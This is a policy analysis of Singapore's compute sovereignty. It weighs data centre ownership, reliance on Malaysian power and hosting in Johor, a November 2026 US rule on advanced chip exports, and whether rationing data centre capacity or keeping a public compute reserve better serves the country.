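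### The four parts of digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to secure and control the computing, data and software it depends on, though people often use the term more narrowly. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes data sovereignty (legal authority over personal and government data) from cloud sovereignty (where services run and who has access to them). Control over compute is separate from both, and is the aspect of digital sovereignty that data centre licensing affects most.

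Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute divide compute sovereignty into three levels in *AI Compute Sovereignty*: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the accelerators. A fourth question is whose law applies, since a data centre in one country can be subject to another country's law. The table applies all four questions to Singapore.

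| Part | Singapore's position | Would a larger quota help? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machines stand | Over 1.6 GW at home, including 200 MW not yet built; a growing share of regional capacity in Johor | Yes |
| Who owns them | Local and foreign landlords; foreign companies run the largest clouds | Only if local companies received it |
| Whose law applies | Singapore's, plus the law of each foreign company's home country | A little |
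| Who supplies the chips | Foreign companies, above all NVIDIA | No |

Singapore's strongest point on digital sovereignty is location. Hawkins and colleagues counted 225 data centre clusters run by nine leading cloud companies, which together hold about 70% of the world market. The 132 clusters with accelerators were in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

On ownership, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified as sovereign. Singapore did not, because none of the nine companies is Singaporean. The census leaves out smaller local providers, such as Singtel, so it understates what Singaporean companies control. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run large cloud services in Singapore, and a bank that rents from them depends on decisions made in the United States. Data centre ownership is more evenly split. Two of the second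 tender's four winners have their headquarters in the United States and the other two in Singapore.

The nationality of a data centre's owner matters because governments claim authority over their own companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can force a company to hand over data wherever it is stored. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects meant for AI, the American share by value was 56%.

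These estimates are rough because Richardson and colleagues identified no operator for more than half the projects and counted Equinix, which mainly rents out space, alongside cloud companies. The difference matters because an American court order could make a cloud company produce a customer's files, while an order to a landlord might shut a room but would not by itself produce the tenant's files.

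Singapore extends its own law in the same way, through the major FDI licence. The minister's emergency powers over major services probably do not cover a provider that gradually sells its capacity to higher-paying customers elsewhere.

Publicly funded computers give a government more control than "sovereign" services bought from foreign suppliers. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre serves researchers, and the Act's exemptions would let ministers build more such sites without a DC licence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviews sovereign services from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and finds that they can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence without removing it.

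### Relying on Johor

Many companies in Singapore now use servers in Johor, where Malaysian ministers decide who gets power and water. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, has said that federal agencies will manage data centres' demand to protect existing supply to industry and households. Any Malaysian minister would have to promise the same. In a shortage, a data centre serving customers in Singapore would have no special claim to power or water.

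Malaysia has already raised electricity charges for data centres and restricted new data centres unrelated to AI. That restriction could cover the storage and payment systems that Singapore companies would most want to host there. Singapore also hopes to import more electricity through Malaysia, which plans to send power from Sarawak, on Borneo, to Peninsular Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore's two main ways around its own limits, hosting in Johor and importing power, therefore both depend partly on Malaysia and its grid.

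The more likely problem with depending on Johor is that it will gradually become more expensive and more selective just as Singapore companies come to need it. Malaysia is less likely to use this dependence against Singapore, because the two governments share a special economic zone and treating customers badly would damage Malaysia's own industry.

### The American rule on chips

Singapore has no influence over the supply of accelerators, and in November 2026 the United States tightened its control. American rules had barred companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips, but those companies could apparently still rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security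 (BIS) issued a rule to close this route, which took effect three days later.

One part of the rule applies worldwide. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Data centres that share workloads count as one.

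The threshold equals about 750 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Together they would draw a little under 1 MW, less than a third of the load at which Singapore requires a data centre licence. With NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, fewer than 100 accelerators would reach the threshold, not much more than one rack.

The other part applies to five countries that American officials consider likely routes for smuggling: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips sent there need a licence, unless they are for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the licence requirement also covers transfers within each country.

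The exemption works against local ownership of AI computing in Singapore. An American company and a Singaporean one could rent neighbouring halls in the same Jurong Island building, and the American company could fill its hall with new accelerators while the Singaporean company waited for a licence. A government that wanted more local ownership would therefore be steering capacity towards companies that find it harder to get chips.

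The rule also applies to chips already in place, even those that arrived years ago. If a data centre in Singapore starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, someone must get American permission. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027. ByteDance, which won capacity in the pilot with AirTrunk, could need that permission for a project that Singapore chose on its own strategic grounds. An exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those social media companies use, may cover part of its work.

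Operators must now record who ultimately owns their customers, because suppliers cannot ship chips to data centres that do not disclose this. Malaysia's government plans to require the country's data centres to disclose their accelerator imports and power use. Unless Singapore's regulator, IMDA, adds a similar requirement to its licences, American officials may know more than it does about who uses the chips in Singapore.

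### The case for selective hosting

Supporters of selective hosting can accept the points above about dependence and still argue that a larger quota would do little to reduce it. If Singapore doubled its data centres, American companies would still design the chips and run the biggest clouds, and American officials could still restrict both. Singapore would have used scarce power mainly to increase the computing located on its territory, where it is already strong. Hawkins and colleagues point to the same trade-off, in which attracting data centres can make a country's supply of computing more secure but also increases its energy, water and land use.

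Mah argues that there is little point in Singapore being the "factory" for AI training. The country wants the talent and know-how, and it can have them without the carbon emissions, because a company that trains its model in Johor or Texas can still employ its engineers in Singapore.

Scarcity also gives a small state bargaining power. In a 2025 study of cloud geography, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins counted the large cloud sites that three American and three Chinese companies had in October 2023. Of the 316 outside the two home countries, 219 were American and 97 Chinese. Places that had been in military disputes with one power tended to host fewer of its sites, even after allowing for trade. The researchers conclude that host governments have a real choice, because they control their territory and can turn investors away. The sample has only 37 places, so the pattern is only suggestive, and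 it weakens when the model allows for differences between individual countries.

With 20 bidders for four awards, Singapore could be more selective than a government that accepts every applicant, and it used that power to obtain green energy and economic commitments. The American chip rule has since narrowed its choice of suppliers, because a Chinese cloud company in Singapore may no longer be able to get advanced chips.

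Brookings (2026), an American think tank, calls the general approach "managed interdependence". Governments map what they depend on at each layer, from minerals to applications, then diversify their suppliers and make it easy to switch between them. For a country of Singapore's size, this is more realistic than self-sufficiency.

### The case that rationing leaves Singapore dependent

The opposing argument is that Singapore should approve surplus capacity in advance, as insurance against a shortage. A data centre there takes about three and a half years to open after an award, and new power stations take longer. If computing becomes scarce in 2029, the country will have only the capacity that ministers approved by 2026.

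Control over data centres also gives a government powers that a contract cannot, such as rewriting licences in an emergency or ordering a provider to keep a service running, but only if the machines are within its jurisdiction. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that sovereignty depends on whether infrastructure exists locally at all, and describes countries without AI computing as a "Compute Desert". *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) adds that computing work cannot move freely because it depends on power, cooling and fast connections. For example, a hospital that needs an answer in milliseconds cannot switch to a data centre as far away as Texas.

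Singapore already has substantial data centre capacity, but its tenders have released only about 40 MW a year since 2019, or 2.5% of existing capacity, while demand for AI has grown much faster. As AI agents spread, capacity that seems ample today could be too little by 2030. Local firms would then compete for space with global companies that can pay more, and small local firms would lose out.

Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* makes a more modest version of this argument. It argues that a country cannot own every layer of AI, but needs enough fallback computing of its own to make its rules credible and its dependence reversible. Without that capacity, a foreign supplier can ignore the rules when they matter most.

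### What more megawatts would buy

The disagreement is about what kind of shortage Singapore should prepare for. If chips run short, extra data centre space does not help. If a foreign government orders its companies to cut off customers, an American-run data centre in Jurong may be as unavailable as one in Virginia. More commercial capacity helps mainly when buildings and power are scarce worldwide, and even then the tenants with contracts keep the space.

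Singapore already hosts far more computing than its residents need. In 2024 its data centres had about 495 MW of equipment running at any moment, enough to answer several billion chatbot queries a day if all of it had been modern AI servers. But the country lacks a guaranteed claim on some of that capacity, and another 200 MW leased to global companies for ten years would not provide one.

A reserve would use much less power. If the government set aside 10 MW, 5% of the capacity in its second tender, for hospitals, public services and local researchers, the site could hold up to 4,000 Rubin accelerators and answer about 86 million chatbot queries a day, or 14 for each resident. If everyone used agents instead, it could handle about one request each a day, so it would serve essential users rather than the whole economy. The building alone would cost around US$145 million, and the accelerators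 several times that.

This makes selective hosting the stronger policy if the government reserves some computing capacity for itself, which neither tender is known to have done. A public reserve would not make Singapore independent, because its chips would need replacing every few years, and under the November rule each purchase by a Singaporean body would probably need an American licence.
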